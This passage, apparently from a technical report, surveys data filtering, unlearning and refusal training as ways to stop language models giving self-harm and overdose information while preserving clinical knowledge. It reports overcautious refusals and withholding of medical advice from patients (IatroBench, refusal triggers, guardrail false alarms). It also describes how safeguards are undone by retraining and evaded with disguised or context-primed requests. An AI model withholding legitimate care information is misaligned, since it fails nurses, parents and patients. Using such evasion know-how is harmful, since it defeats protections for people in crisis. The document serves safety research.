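Filtering only withholds text, but in *DETER*, Maria Ios Glarou and Martin Jaggi also used the withheld text to push models away from medicine. They trained models with 113 million to 1.03 billion weights on the same educational web pages. They used a classifier to rank the documents by medical content and removed the most medical ones, which held 20% of the corpus's tokens. Once every 50 training steps, they adjusted the weights to make the model less likely to produce some of the most medical of the removed text. This step, which they call suppression, adds about 2% to the training computation.

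The filter was deliberately broad. In a test, it caught 99% of the medical documents, but only 45% of the documents it removed were medical. Glarou and Jaggi chose the suppression documents more strictly, so that 94% were medical, because mistakes there do more harm. If a poison centre's leaflet ended up among them, the model would be trained against it instead of just never seeing it.

The table gives the results for the largest models. The unlearning method is RMU, which disrupts a finished model's internal response to a chosen subject. The researchers applied it to the document-filtered model.

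| Method | General questions | Biology questions | Medical questions | Medical text needed to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | +0.03 | +0.44 | +1.27 | 0.10 million tokens |
| Token filtering | +0.12 | +1.01 | +3.04 | 0.23 million tokens |
| Document filtering, then RMU | +0.16 | +1.13 | +4.69 | 0.15 million tokens |
| Document filtering with suppression | +0.16 | +0.59 | +4.09 | 2.09 million tokens |

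The three columns for questions show the increase, relative to the unfiltered model, in the average negative log-likelihood per token of the correct answer. A higher value means the model finds the answer less probable. With the usual natural logarithm, an increase of *d* makes each token of the answer *e^d* times less probable on (geometric) average. Suppression made tokens in correct medical answers about 60 times less probable (*e*^4.09) and those in correct biology answers about 1.8 times less probable (*e*^0.59).

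Suppression was therefore quite selective. It reduced performance on biology less than token filtering did, though somewhat more than document filtering alone. But even document filtering lowered the per-token probability of correct biology answers by a factor of about 1.6, while hardly affecting general questions. If biology stands for the medicine that a self-harm filter should preserve, the loss in biology is the main concern.

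Glarou and Jaggi suppressed only web pages, but the models also became worse at predicting medical research articles and answering medical questions. This wider effect is useful when the target is all of medicine. If a developer suppressed self-harm instructions, however, it could also damage the model's knowledge of overdose treatment, which involves many of the same words and facts.

The biology results support the same conclusion. The researchers separated papers in subjects close to medicine, such as pharmacology, toxicology and epidemiology, from other biology papers. Among the biology tests, suppression did the most damage to these subjects at every model size. In the smallest models, the loss on the other biology abstracts rose 1.11 times as much as the loss on medical articles. Limiting suppression to the medical tokens within each document lowered this ratio to 1.04 but also made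 the models easier to retrain.

An optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights, keeps running statistics about earlier adjustments. Some of the damage depended on whether ordinary training and suppression shared these statistics. In a small model, loss on biology abstracts rose by 25.60 when the statistics were shared and by 0.57 when they were separate. Loss on general text differed by only 0.01 between the two setups, so a developer who checked only general text would have missed that the model had lost almost all its ability in biology, the neighbouring subject.

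### What it takes to relearn medicine

The last column of the table shows how much medical research text each model needed before it could predict such text as well as the unfiltered model. Suppression increased this about twentyfold over document filtering alone, from 0.10 million to 2.09 million tokens. Both amounts are small. The first is about the length of a novel, and the second is 0.01% of the text used in pretraining.

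A model can also catch up on this measure without relearning medical facts. Glarou and Jaggi tested their models with 521 million weights on medical questions at the point when they caught up. The document-filtered model was still 1.54 worse than the unfiltered one on the scale in the table, compared with 1.37 before the extra training. It had probably learned the style and vocabulary of research articles without learning the answers. The suppressed model's gap had narrowed from 5.33 to 2.32, so it also still lacked a good deal of medical knowledge.

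These token counts therefore don't show how much text would restore a particular fact, such as the threshold for drug X. A few repetitions of one sentence might be enough. With more retraining, the suppressed model also lost its advantage over the token-filtered one on medical questions.

Both teams found that their best method withstood retraining better than RMU did. With Rathi and Radford's largest models, undoing document filtering took 1.5 times as many tokens as undoing RMU, and undoing token removal took 13 times as many. In *DETER*, applying RMU to a filtered model made it slightly more resistant, but undoing suppression took about 14 times as much retraining as undoing RMU. Token filtering had a smaller advantage over document filtering in *DETER*, taking only about twice as many tokens to undo. The two studies used different models, filters and optimisers, so it is hard to tell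 which of these explains the smaller advantage.

A person in crisis is unlikely to retrain a model, so the developer of an ordinary app would have little reason to accept more damage to the model's knowledge of toxicology in exchange for resistance to retraining.

### Cutting a small region out of medicine

Token filtering is most promising for pages where the dangerous part is short and unnecessary. A news report about a death may describe the method in one sentence, and a memoir of depression may include a paragraph about planning a suicide. A token filter could hide that passage and let the model learn from the rest. WHO similarly advises journalists to report a suicide without describing the method.

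Token filtering helps much less with a figure that clinicians need, such as the threshold for drug X. If the classifier labels tokens by content, it hides the figure everywhere, and the model may learn all of a poisons handbook's advice except the number it depends on. If the classifier labels them by context, the model still learns the figure from the handbook. Filtering tokens does less damage in either case because the surrounding text survives, but the developer still has to decide whether the model should learn the figure.

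Masking a threshold in a handbook leaves it in the model's context while the model trains on the treatment advice that follows, so the model may still learn some of the connection between them. Removing the threshold leaves a gap in the treatment rule. Removal should therefore hide the threshold more thoroughly but do more damage to the clinical reasoning that depends on it. Nobody seems to have measured this trade-off within medicine.

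The biology results suggest that narrow filtering could leave most medical knowledge intact. They are much less reassuring about toxicology, because filtering and suppression did the most damage in the subjects closest to the target. This is another reason to filter only sentences that give practical instructions and to keep treatment thresholds.

### What small models cannot show

Rathi and Radford found that as models grew, filtering became more effective and retraining took a smaller share of the original training text. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) offer an explanation for both trends. They withheld the training signal for particular skills, such as responding to check in chess, from models with up to 7 billion weights. They then compared models that were equally good at everything else.

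A model without examples of a skill still learns part of it from the rest of the corpus. Marosi and Antal express the change in the log-odds of a correct response as:

ln[(f + τ) ÷ (1 + τ)]

Here *f* is the share of the skill's examples that survive filtering, and τ is the contribution of the rest of the corpus relative to that of the skill's own examples. In the chess models, τ fell from about 0.15 to 0.015 as the models improved. If a filter leaves 5% of the examples, the filtered model's odds of a correct response fall from about 17% of the unfiltered model's odds (0.20 ÷ 1.15) to about 6% (0.065 ÷ 1.015), because the skill's own examples come to matter more. The formula worked well for this chess skill and for the capitals of countries, but other skills needed an extra adjustment.

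The capitals are the closer comparison to drug facts. The researchers let models with 7 billion weights read the names of capitals but didn't train them to predict those names. When they later restored this training, the most advanced versions reached the target accuracy with 1.1% and 1.8% of the tokens that a new model needed. Earlier versions needed 11% to 22%, or never reached it. A scrambled list of capitals took 12 times as many tokens to learn as the true one, so the models had presumably already learned something about the true capitals.

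A model might learn about drug X in the same way if a developer masked its threshold but left the number readable. It would probably learn less if the developer replaced the number with a placeholder. But a threshold for a rarely used drug appears in far fewer documents than the capital of France does, so the saving could be much smaller.

Related text mattered too. When Marosi and Antal also withheld training on other positions that involve the king's safety, the estimated contribution of the rest of the corpus fell by 63%. A self-harm filter that preserved toxicology would leave the model with a lot of related text, which would help its medical competence but also make the missing facts easier to infer or relearn.

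Experiments at this scale can also miss damage, because small models have little medical knowledge to lose. Rathi and Radford's smaller models did too poorly on medical exams, even without filtering, for any effect of filtering to be visible in their scores.

The trend towards more effective filtering may also reverse. Rathi and Radford suggest that much larger models might learn a dangerous capability from a few examples that a filter misses or a search tool supplies. A single figure about drug X would be especially easy to learn this way.

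### A filtered model for the public and a full one for clinicians

Rathi and Radford warn that classifier-based filtering is hard to get right for dual-use information, which has both good and harmful uses. With such information, developers care more about what a user can get from the model than about what information the model contains. Rathi and Radford still consider filtering safer because safeguards added later are easy to defeat, but they recommend using both.

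One proposal for models whose weights stay private is to give the public a filtered version and trusted users a full one. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* objects that filtering produces one fixed model, so two versions would require two very expensive training runs. It adds that some dual-use knowledge may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate.

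Rathi and Radford think a developer could avoid the second full run by training the filtered model on the missing text afterwards. They base this on the finding that filtering matters most early in training, since starting the filter 40% of the way through made it about ten times less effective. However, that experiment did not test removing a filter late in training, which is what they propose.

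Marosi and Antal tested something closer to the proposal by training a model with 7 billion weights on a corpus from which they had removed nearly all text about the programming language Rust. When they resumed training on the full corpus, the model closed half of its gap in predicting Rust terms with 2.1% of the tokens an unfiltered model had needed to reach the same accuracy. After more training, the share of its Rust programs that compiled (passed the basic check needed to run) rose from 18% to 37%, compared with 41% for the unfiltered model. A developer could probably restore a model's knowledge of toxicology the same way, for far less than the cost of a new model, though rare facts might need extra repetition.

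This arrangement suits hospitals and poison centres, whose staff a company can verify. It does less for parents, volunteers on crisis lines and relatives of someone at risk, who would use the public version. A filter broad enough to remove every dangerous threshold could also damage the advice they need, so the public filter still needs to be narrow even if clinicians have a full model.

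## Unlearning after training: how much is removed and what is damaged

Filtering has to happen before training, so a developer whose model already contains the threshold for drug X must either train a new model or try unlearning. Some unlearning methods lower the probability of the unwanted text, and others change the internal activity that the text produces.

### How the main methods work

Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training by making the unwanted text less probable. Sasaki and colleagues write the quantity to minimise as

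E_F[log p(x)]

where p(x) is the probability that the model gives to a text x, and E_F is the average over the forget set. Developers usually add ordinary training on the retain set, a combination that researchers call gradient difference.

The logarithm of the answer's probability has no lower limit. A fall in probability from 0.01 to 0.0001 counts as much as a further fall to 0.000001, so training keeps lowering the probability long after the model has stopped giving the answer, and this can ruin the model's ability to write at all.

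Negative preference optimisation (NPO) pushes less as it succeeds. It treats the forget set as examples of answers to avoid, and minimises

(2/β) · E_F[log(1 + (p(x) ÷ p₀(x))^β)]

where p₀(x) is the original model's probability and β controls how soon the push weakens. At first, NPO pushes on each example exactly as hard as gradient ascent does. With β at 0.1, the push has dropped to about 18% of that strength once an answer is ten billion times less probable than before. For an answer of 20 tokens, that means each token is about a third as probable.

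Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on the model's internal state instead of its output. As a text passes through a chosen layer, it produces a long list of numbers, h(x). RMU minimises

E_F‖h(x) − c·u‖² + α · E_R‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖²

where u is a random direction, c sets its length, h₀(x) is the original model's state, E_R is the average over the retain set and α balances the two goals. The first term drives the state for unwanted text towards a meaningless target, and the second keeps the state for other text where it was.

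Circuit breaking has no random target. *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety* (2025) describes it as making the internal state for harmful text orthogonal to (at right angles to) the original one. It minimises

a · E_F[max(0, cos(h(x), h₀(x)))] + b · E_R‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖

where the cosine is 1 if the two states point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles, and a and b are weights.

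None of these formulas distinguishes clinical facts from harmful ones. If a page in the forget set gives the figure for drug X, the method trains the model away from the figure, the symptoms and the units together, and only training on the retain set counteracts this.

### Why neighbouring knowledge falls too

Suppose that a model's internal state consisted of only two numbers, so that each kind of request was an arrow on a sheet of graph paper. Requests for self-harm instructions point along (1, 0). Questions about treating an overdose point along (0.8, 0.6), about 37 degrees away. A pair of weights, (2, 1), determines how strongly the model answers each:

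- harmful request: 2 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 2
- clinical question: 2 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.6 = 2.2

Unlearning cuts the first weight from 2 to 1. The harmful score falls from 2 to 1, and the clinical score falls from 2.2 to 1.4 because it also depends on that weight. The clinical score would not have changed if the arrows had been at right angles. It would have fallen as much as the harmful score if the arrows had coincided, as they might when both requests depend on the figure for drug X.

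*Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models* (2026) found that the direction distinguishing self-harm text in an early layer of a model does not carry over to late layers. A change that accurately targets self-harm content at one layer may therefore miss it at another.

*The WMDP Benchmark* introduced RMU in 2024. RMU brought scores on hazardous biology and cybersecurity close to chance and barely changed the general exam score. It also removed knowledge of introductory virology and computer security, the exam subjects most like the targets, but not of general biology or computer science. RMU's side effects on biology in *DETER*, where medicine was the target, fit this pattern of damage to closely related subjects.

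The damage can also reach subjects that seem unrelated. In *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) looked for items whose internal representations overlapped, whatever their meaning. They then unlearned one group and tested another that they had not tried to remove. When the second group consisted of biomedical terms, a Llama model's average score on simple questions about them fell from 0.83 to 0.51 under gradient ascent and to 0.44 under NPO, where 1 means every answer was correct. Scores on a control group fell much less, from 0.74 to 0.67 and 0.70 respectively.

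Li and colleagues chose the overlapping items to show how an attacker could misuse removal requests, so these figures are close to a worst case. Across all their experiments, unlearning the chosen items lowered the untargeted scores by an average of 0.33, compared with 0.05 for random items. Still, a developer who unlearned self-harm methods and then tested only toxicology could miss damage elsewhere in medicine.

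Repairing the damage is difficult for the same reason. After gradient ascent, a repair step raised the Llama model's score on the biomedical terms from 0.51 to 0.81, but also raised its score on the items it was supposed to forget from 0.52 to 0.66.

### Whether the knowledge is gone or hidden

A model that no longer gives an answer may still hold the information in its weights. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested this with small models trained on English and Korean text. They wanted a bilingual model to forget Korean, so they trained an "oracle" model on English text only and adjusted the bilingual model until its outputs nearly matched the oracle's on both languages.

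The adjusted model behaved as if it had unlearned Korean almost perfectly. But when the researchers trained it on Korean again, it relearned the language much faster than the oracle learned it. A new model with random starting weights, trained to match the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle. The adjusted model must therefore have kept something useful that didn't show in its outputs. An experiment with arithmetic gave the same result.

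Rosati, Zeng and colleagues retrained models that had unlearned hazardous biology (*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, February 2026). They varied the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights, and stopped when a model passed 60% on the WMDP biology questions or had received about 500 updates. TAR, one of the methods in the table, was designed to resist retraining.

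| Unlearning method | Score before retraining | Final score at the lowest learning rate | Updates to pass 60% at the highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.2% | 60.7% | 10 |
| Gradient difference | 22.7% | 44.4% | 50 |
| NPO | 28.2% | 50.6% | 46 |
| RMU | 25.9% | 55.8% | 23 |
| Circuit breaking | 25.1% | 59.5% | 23 |
| TAR | 29.0% | 30.7% | 66 |

TAR appeared to prevent relearning at the lowest learning rate tested, but with a proper search over learning rates, none of the existing methods prevented it.

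Some of the recovered knowledge may not have been hidden in the weights. The model with no unlearning also rose from 48.2% to over 60%, so the retraining must have taught it some new biology or better exam technique. But the unlearned models started near chance and still caught up within a few dozen updates, while the strongly filtered model from *Deep Ignorance* needed 126 updates at the same rate. This comparison is rough because the filtered model was a different model and started from 40.8%.

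Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) give more recent figures for NPO in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*. After unlearning, their model scored 26% on hazardous biology. Three passes through a set of retraining examples raised the score to 51%, and in a test that varied the number of examples, retraining on 60 raised it to 63%. When the researchers added a step that makes retraining less effective, these two retraining scores fell to 26% and 36%. They say the step slows harmful retraining but does not prevent it. Their retain set was general encyclopaedia text, and they report no medical test for the unlearning experiment.

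Retraining is a minor threat for self-harm, but these results undermine a developer's claim to have removed the figure for drug X if the only evidence is that the model no longer gives it.

### Training a new model on the unlearned one's outputs

The oracle experiment gave Lee and colleagues the idea for a remedy based on distillation, which means training a new model to imitate an existing one. Companies often do this, usually to make a smaller and cheaper version. The new model learns from the old one's outputs and doesn't inherit its weights, so if the old model has unlearned a subject and no longer shows it, the new one has little chance to pick it up.

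Distillation after unlearning made relearning much slower in both the language and arithmetic experiments, and some of the distilled models were nearly as resistant as one trained on perfectly filtered data. Training a new model from random weights is expensive, so the researchers also tried partly damaging the unlearned model and repairing it by distillation:

starting weights = (1 − α) · unlearned weights + α · β · random noise

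A higher α destroys more of the hidden knowledge but makes the repair take longer. At its strongest setting, the method produced a model as resistant as one trained on perfectly filtered data, while using 60% to 80% as much computation. It also required labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, which is an advantage for self-harm because experts would have to do the labelling.

The method was less successful with hazardous knowledge in an ordinary model. On WMDP, it made relearning harder for a model with 2 billion weights, but the model's general exam score fell by nearly 5 points on average. Other methods had a similar trade-off between resistance to relearning and general performance. Lee and colleagues attribute the result to insufficient training, since they repaired the model with only 0.015% as much text as it had seen in pretraining.

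Distillation also passes on the first model's mistakes. In the arithmetic experiment, which was meant to remove multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction, RMU left the model with 62% accuracy on the retained operations, compared with 80% for a method that makes the model's unwanted answers as uncertain as possible. RMU also gave weaker results after distillation. A model that had lost part of its toxicology during unlearning would pass the same gaps on to the new model, where they would be as hard to repair as the unwanted knowledge was to recover. Nobody seems to have measured this in medicine.

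### Trying to protect the benign neighbour

In October 2026, Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, proposed allowing only those weight changes that leave benign questions alone. The method starts with pairs of questions from the same field, one hazardous and one legitimate. It runs the legitimate ones through the model, records the internal states, and finds the main directions V that account for 95% of their activity. It then removes those directions from every update:

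P = I − V·Vᵀ

new weights = W + ΔW·P

Here W is the original weight matrix, ΔW is the change that unlearning would make, and I is the identity matrix. If a state h lies entirely within the protected directions, then P·h = 0 and the update does not affect it.

On the graph paper, this means subtracting (1, −1.33) from the weights instead of (1, 0), so they become (1, 2.33). The harmful score still falls to 1, and the clinical score stays at 2.2. But the step is two-thirds longer, and it also changes the scores of unprotected subjects. The score for a third subject along (0, 1) rises to 2.33, whereas the simpler change would have left it at 1. The step must be longer when the angle between the harmful and clinical arrows is smaller. At 8 degrees it is about seven times as long as the simple one, and if the arrows coincide, no such step exists.

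Ronchetti tested two versions of the method on four models with 3 to 4 billion weights. The table shows results for the version that trains a small set of additional weights by gradient ascent, at the 95% setting. Each cell gives the result before and after unlearning.

| Model | Hazardous requests answered | Hazardous cybersecurity exam | General exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 22.5% → 3.9% | 49.3% → 48.0% | 73.9% → 72.9% |
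| Gemma-3-4B | 30.6% → 23.3% | 41.1% → 40.6% | 57.1% → 56.3% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 98.8% → 99.6% | 42.7% → 42.1% | 58.0% → 58.2% |
| Granite-4.2-3B | 78.0% → 66.9% | 38.4% → 28.1% | 52.4% → 32.3% |

The method nearly stopped Qwen from answering hazardous requests but left almost all the hazardous knowledge in place. It had no effect on SmolLM, which rarely refused anything beforehand. Ronchetti concludes that the method mainly steers a model towards refusals it already tends to make. Of the four models, only Granite lost much hazardous knowledge, and it also lost 20 points on the general exam.

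The paper reports "boundary accuracy" of 99.8% to 100% on the legitimate questions for all four models. But this measures only whether a model attempted an answer, so a confident wrong answer counts as a success. Granite scored 99.8% even though its general knowledge had collapsed. A model made to unlearn self-harm methods could score equally well while giving nurses false thresholds.

The guarantee also covers only the main directions found in the sample questions, and a rare antidote would contribute very little to those. More samples would help but leave less room for unlearning. In one set of layers, going from 10 to 500 questions increased the protected share of dimensions from 4.0% to 26.6%.

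Ronchetti tested hazardous knowledge only in cybersecurity, not biology or medicine, and reported no direct comparison with RMU or NPO. The method withstood 100 retraining updates on Qwen, but unlearning had lowered that model's score on hazardous knowledge by only about one point, so there was little to recover.

### Tests on medical models and harmful requests

Without an experiment on unlearning self-harm methods, the nearest evidence is a comparison Sasaki and colleagues made while testing their own method. They applied gradient ascent to 40,000 harmful questions and answers of many kinds while training the same models on medical instructions. They also trained copies on the medical instructions alone, which isolates the effect of unlearning.

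| Model | Medical exams: medical training only | Medical exams: with unlearning | Disguised harmful requests that succeeded after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 38.2% | 39.0% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45.0% | 47.0% | 24% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 35.7% | 35.6% | 23% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 48.0% | 46.3% | 42% |

The exam columns average four sets of medical multiple-choice questions. Unlearning barely changed these averages, and two models improved. This is mildly encouraging, but most harmful requests have nothing to do with medicine, and the medical training done at the same time may have repaired some of the damage. The smallest models also scored not far above guessing. A developer would learn much more from repeating the experiment with a forget set limited to self-harm and an exam limited to poisoning.

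*SafeLLM* (2025) also made models unlearn harmful outputs. It reports that the models kept their scores on general science and truthfulness questions, but those questions would not reveal a loss of toxicology knowledge.

Unlearning research on medical models mostly concerns privacy. *AMNESIA* (Davoudi, Iranmanesh and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on 8,820 patients' notes and then made it forget some of the patients. Forgetting cancer patients damaged its answers about the cancer patients it was supposed to remember. On a scale from 0 to 1, their quality fell to about 0.83 when the model had to forget 441 cancer patients and to about 0.37 when it had to forget 2,205. Answers about patients with other diseases stayed at 0.90 to 0.95. These figures are for RMU and a variant of NPO. Gradient difference did worse and often made the model repeat itself.

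The larger forget set contained 83% of the cancer patients, far more of the related material than a self-harm forget set would. The questions were also about individual cases, so they don't measure the model's general knowledge of cancer. But an average over all the remaining patients would have hidden much of the damage, just as an average medical score could hide the loss of advice on poisons.

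### Is suppression enough for an ordinary chat service?

A person using a chat app can't change the model's weights, so if unlearning reliably stopped the model from giving the figure for drug X, it wouldn't matter to that person whether the figure was gone or hidden. Rosati and colleagues similarly distinguish between preventing accidental misuse and stopping a motivated attacker. A safeguard can be useful for the first even if it fails at the second.

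For a chat service, the relevant test is whether the user can still get the answer by rewording the question or approaching it gradually. In Sasaki and colleagues' experiment, none of the direct harmful questions succeeded after unlearning, but between a fifth and two-fifths of the disguised ones did. Training the same models to prefer safe answers let fewer disguised questions succeed in all four cases. Ronchetti's method lowered Qwen's rate of answering hazardous requests from 17.9% to 1.5%, but the rate was 15.8% when one harmless question and answer from the same field came first. The original model's rate in that context was 37.4%. A distressed person could easily create a similar context just by asking about their medicines first, without trying to trick the model.

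Suppression therefore offers some protection, but it fails in much the same situations as refusals. Unlearning is better than refusals only if the user can't get the fact from the model, however they ask.

If a developer achieved this, nurses could no longer get the fact from the model either. Unlearning is therefore hard to justify for treatment thresholds in a chat service, even if suppression works. It is easier to justify for information about practical planning.

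Open-weight models need more lasting protection because a developer can undo a safeguard by accident. In *Deep Ignorance*, for example, harmless training undid circuit breaking. Rosati and colleagues propose altering the weights so that the model behaves as before but breaks down when anybody trains it further. They also prove that a knowledgeable attacker can undo this, though doing so makes the model larger. Their method would probably prevent accidental removal of a safeguard, but as designed it obstructs all further training, including a hospital's attempt to adapt the model to its own work.

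Like filtered models, models that have undergone unlearning often answer fluently but wrongly, as Li and colleagues warn. Sasaki and colleagues check whether the model's predictions are close to random and, if so, replace its answer with a fixed refusal. A chat service could use the same check to direct the user to a poison centre or crisis line.

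## Refusal training: unsafe answers, needless refusals and deployed assistants

Chat assistants already use refusal training, so filtering and unlearning justify their drawbacks only if they work better than it does. An assistant trained to refuse may still give the figure for drug X to a person in crisis, or it may withhold the figure from a nurse. Most studies measure only one of these errors, which makes their results easy to misread.

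### How a model learns to refuse

In the simplest form of refusal training, developers combine examples of refusing harmful requests with examples of answering harmless ones, so that the model doesn't learn to refuse everything. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, write the quantity to minimise as

α · Σ_H loss(refusal, harmful request) + (1 − α) · Σ_B loss(answer, harmless request)

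where H and B are the harmful and harmless sets, the loss is high when the model finds the desired response improbable, and α sets the balance between the two goals. Neither term penalises the model for knowing the figure for drug X. The first only makes a refusal more probable after certain requests, so the figure stays in the weights and may come out after a request that looks different.

The model also has to infer which part of a harmful request warrants refusal. Suppose that in a training example, a user mentions a wish to die and asks how much of drug X is dangerous. Only the wish to die distinguishes this from a worried parent's question, but the model may also learn to associate the drug's name and the words "how much" with refusal. Xue and colleagues call these harmless parts of the request "refusal triggers".

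To test the idea, they had GPT-4o remove the harmful intent from the training examples and gave the resulting harmless requests to the trained models. One model, a version of Meta's Llama 3 modified to refuse very little, refused 3.6% of these requests before refusal training and 71.4% afterwards, with α at 0.2. It still refused 45.4% of versions that GPT-4o had reworded to be much less like the originals.

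Adding many ordinary harmless examples didn't prevent this. The model refused 96% of a set of school mathematics problems when the harmless set was about 22,000 general instructions, but only 1% when it was 248 harmless requests that resembled the harmful ones. With the smaller set, the model still refused 59% of a set of borderline but harmless requests, down from nearly 100%. Harmful requests also succeeded slightly more often (2% to 8% of the time across three tests, up from 0% to 1.4%).

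These are small models, and commercial developers probably use much better training data. But the result suggests that a developer who trains a model to refuse questions about overdose should also train it to answer legitimate ones, from parents and poisons advisers as well as doctors. General medical questions may be too different from these to help.

### Safe completion

Refusal training teaches a model to accept or decline a request. Safe completion instead judges the answer, which should give the safe and useful part of what the user asked for and leave out the harmful detail. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Health-ORSC-Bench*, describe OpenAI's version, which rewards the model during training with the product of two scores:

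reward = safety of the answer × helpfulness of the answer

Suppose a user asks how much of drug X is dangerous, and a grader scores three possible answers from 0 to 1:

| Answer | Safety | Helpfulness | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the figure and nothing else | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| "I can't help with that" | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Explains the limit on the packet, lists signs that need urgent care and asks whether anyone has taken too much | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 |

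Because the scores are multiplied, an answer must be both safe and helpful to score well. OpenAI's researchers reported that the method improved safety on requests with both good and harmful uses and made the model substantially more helpful.

However, the outcome depends on the grader's rules. If the grader treats every treatment threshold as unsafe, the model will learn to withhold thresholds from nurses too. Safe completion also leaves the knowledge in the model, because it rewards only the model's answers.

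*IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) suggests that an assistant may withhold medical knowledge it has, depending on who asks. It contains 22 pairs of clinical cases, each with one version from a patient and one from a doctor. In one pair, the patient has ten days' supply left of a sedative that is dangerous to stop suddenly, and can't get a new prescription in time. Claude Opus 4.6 refused to give the patient a schedule for reducing the dose in all five attempts, though it warned about stopping suddenly and suggested ways to get a prescription. It gave the doctor a schedule all five times.

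Gringras also listed the actions that a good answer should include and marked those likely to conflict with safety training. Across five models, answers to patients included 68.9% of the conflicting actions, while answers to doctors included 82.0%. For the other actions, the figures were nearly equal, at 71.2% and 72.9%. We would expect this pattern if the models were withholding knowledge from patients.

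The size of the effect is much less certain. The comparison of actions covers only eight of the pairs, and the two versions of a case differ in wording and some details as well as in who is asking. Claude Opus 4.6 also marked the answers, including its own. On a 0-to-4 scale of harm from omissions, the average gap between patients and doctors was 0.38 points when Claude marked the answers, 0.22 when Gemini 3 Flash did, and 0.07 when GPT-5.2 did. The GPT-5.2 result is consistent with no gap.

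### How often models answer dangerous medical questions

*When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) introduces MedHarm, a test of how often models give unsafe answers to dangerous medical questions. Its 1,100 questions are split evenly among ten categories. One category covers deliberate overdose, and another covers suicide and euthanasia. Most of the others concern harming somebody else, so the overall scores are only a rough guide to how models answer questions about self-harm.

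Language models drafted the questions, and people with medical backgrounds selected and rewrote them to sound realistic. About 40% of the questions have a professional framing, such as a request for help with a toxicology report. A judge model assessed whether each answer contained any unsafe medical content and whether it gave concrete guidance that somebody could act on. It also scored how well the answer refused and whether it offered safe help. The paper gives the judge model's name as GPT-5 in one place and GPT-5-mini in another.

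The table shows 10 of the 15 models.

| Model | Any unsafe content | Guidance someone could act on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.1% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 7.8% | 5.6% |
| Grok-4.3 | 8.7% | 6.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.6% | 1.5% |
| The same model after one medical tuning | 4.8% | 4.0% |
| The same model after another (UltraMedical) | 61.2% | 47.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 20.7% | 18.6% |
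| OpenBioLLM-8B (medical) | 61.8% | 53.5% |
| JSL-Med-Sft-Llama-3-8B (medical) | 62.7% | 57.2% |

The small differences between the top scores don't mean much. On 200 answers that people had also labelled, the judge agreed with them about unsafe content 91% of the time, so its errors could easily account for a few points. The judge and the top-scoring model are also both from OpenAI. In IatroBench, judges from different developers gave systematically different scores for omissions, and something similar could happen here.

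The rise from 1.6% to 61.2% is far too large for the judge's errors to explain. Li and colleagues also tested the pretrained version of the same Llama model, before any safety training, and 59.7% of its answers were unsafe. Safety training therefore cut the rate to 1.6%, and medical tuning raised it back to roughly its original level. The simplest explanation is that the model had most of the knowledge all along, though the tuning may have added some.

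Medical tuning doesn't have to have this effect. The rate for another version of the same model rose only to 4.8%. A third group of developers started from the pretrained model and included safety examples in their medical training, which lowered the rate from 59.7% to 23.9%. A hospital that adapts an open-weight model should therefore include safety examples in the training and repeat the safety tests afterwards.

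Filtering has its clearest advantage here, because medical tuning can't uncover practical instructions that a model never learned.

MedHarm can't show whether a low rate of unsafe answers comes with needless refusals, because it didn't test the models on matched legitimate questions. A model that refused every medical question would have an unsafe rate of 0%. The score for safe help would penalise it for giving no useful advice in response to harmful questions, but not for refusing a nurse's legitimate question. GPT-5.3 may be very good at telling harmful questions from legitimate ones, or it may be reluctant to discuss dangerous drugs with anyone. To find out, researchers would need to pair each harmful question with a legitimate one about the same drug and the same fact.

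Li and colleagues used 1,000 medical exam questions as a harmless comparison, but only to test guardrails, separate classifiers that can block a question before it reaches the model. Three of the four guardrails blocked at least 94% of the harmful questions and between 3.8% and 7.4% of the exam questions, although an appendix gives lower false-alarm rates for two of them. The fourth blocked only 0.2% of the exam questions but let through more than half of the harmful ones. The published examples of wrongly blocked questions come from palliative care, intensive care and toxicology teaching, subjects close to the material the guardrails are meant to block.

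Guardrails can also make an assistant's replies worse. Without one, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 96.2% for safe help on MedHarm because it usually explained its refusals and redirected the user. With Llama Guard in front of it, the score fell to 1.3% because most replies were only a standard refusal, without the explanation and redirection most likely to help a person in crisis.

### How often models refuse legitimate questions

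Current models hardly ever refuse ordinary medical questions. In *HealMed* (2026), a test in nine languages, GPT-5.4 explicitly refused 0.06% of open-ended questions, or about 2 in 3,600. Gemini 3 Flash refused none, and the older GPT-4o refused 0.44%, mostly in Swahili and Zulu. In English, none of the four models tested refused any of the 400 questions.

These figures are weak evidence about how the model handles questions on poisoning. If 4 of the 400 English questions concerned poisoning, a model that refused half of such questions would have about a 6% chance of answering all four (0.5⁴). With only one such question, the chance would be 50%. The researchers also counted an answer as a refusal only if the model declined explicitly and gave no substantive information, so a vague answer that left out the threshold a nurse had asked for wouldn't count.

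Multiple-choice exams have the same limitation, where a model usually only has to pick a letter. An exam question also describes a fictional patient and lists possible answers, so it looks much less like a request for dangerous information than a short message about drug X.

Refusals become far more common when legitimate work resembles something dangerous. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, gave 19 models 141 protein-design tasks in groups of three. Each group posed the same task for a harmless human protein, a protein from a dangerous microbe, and a toxin or a protein from one of the most tightly controlled organisms. They measured how well a model distinguished the risks with Youden's J:

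J = share of highest-risk tasks refused − share of harmless tasks refused

A model that refuses everything scores 0, as does one that refuses nothing.

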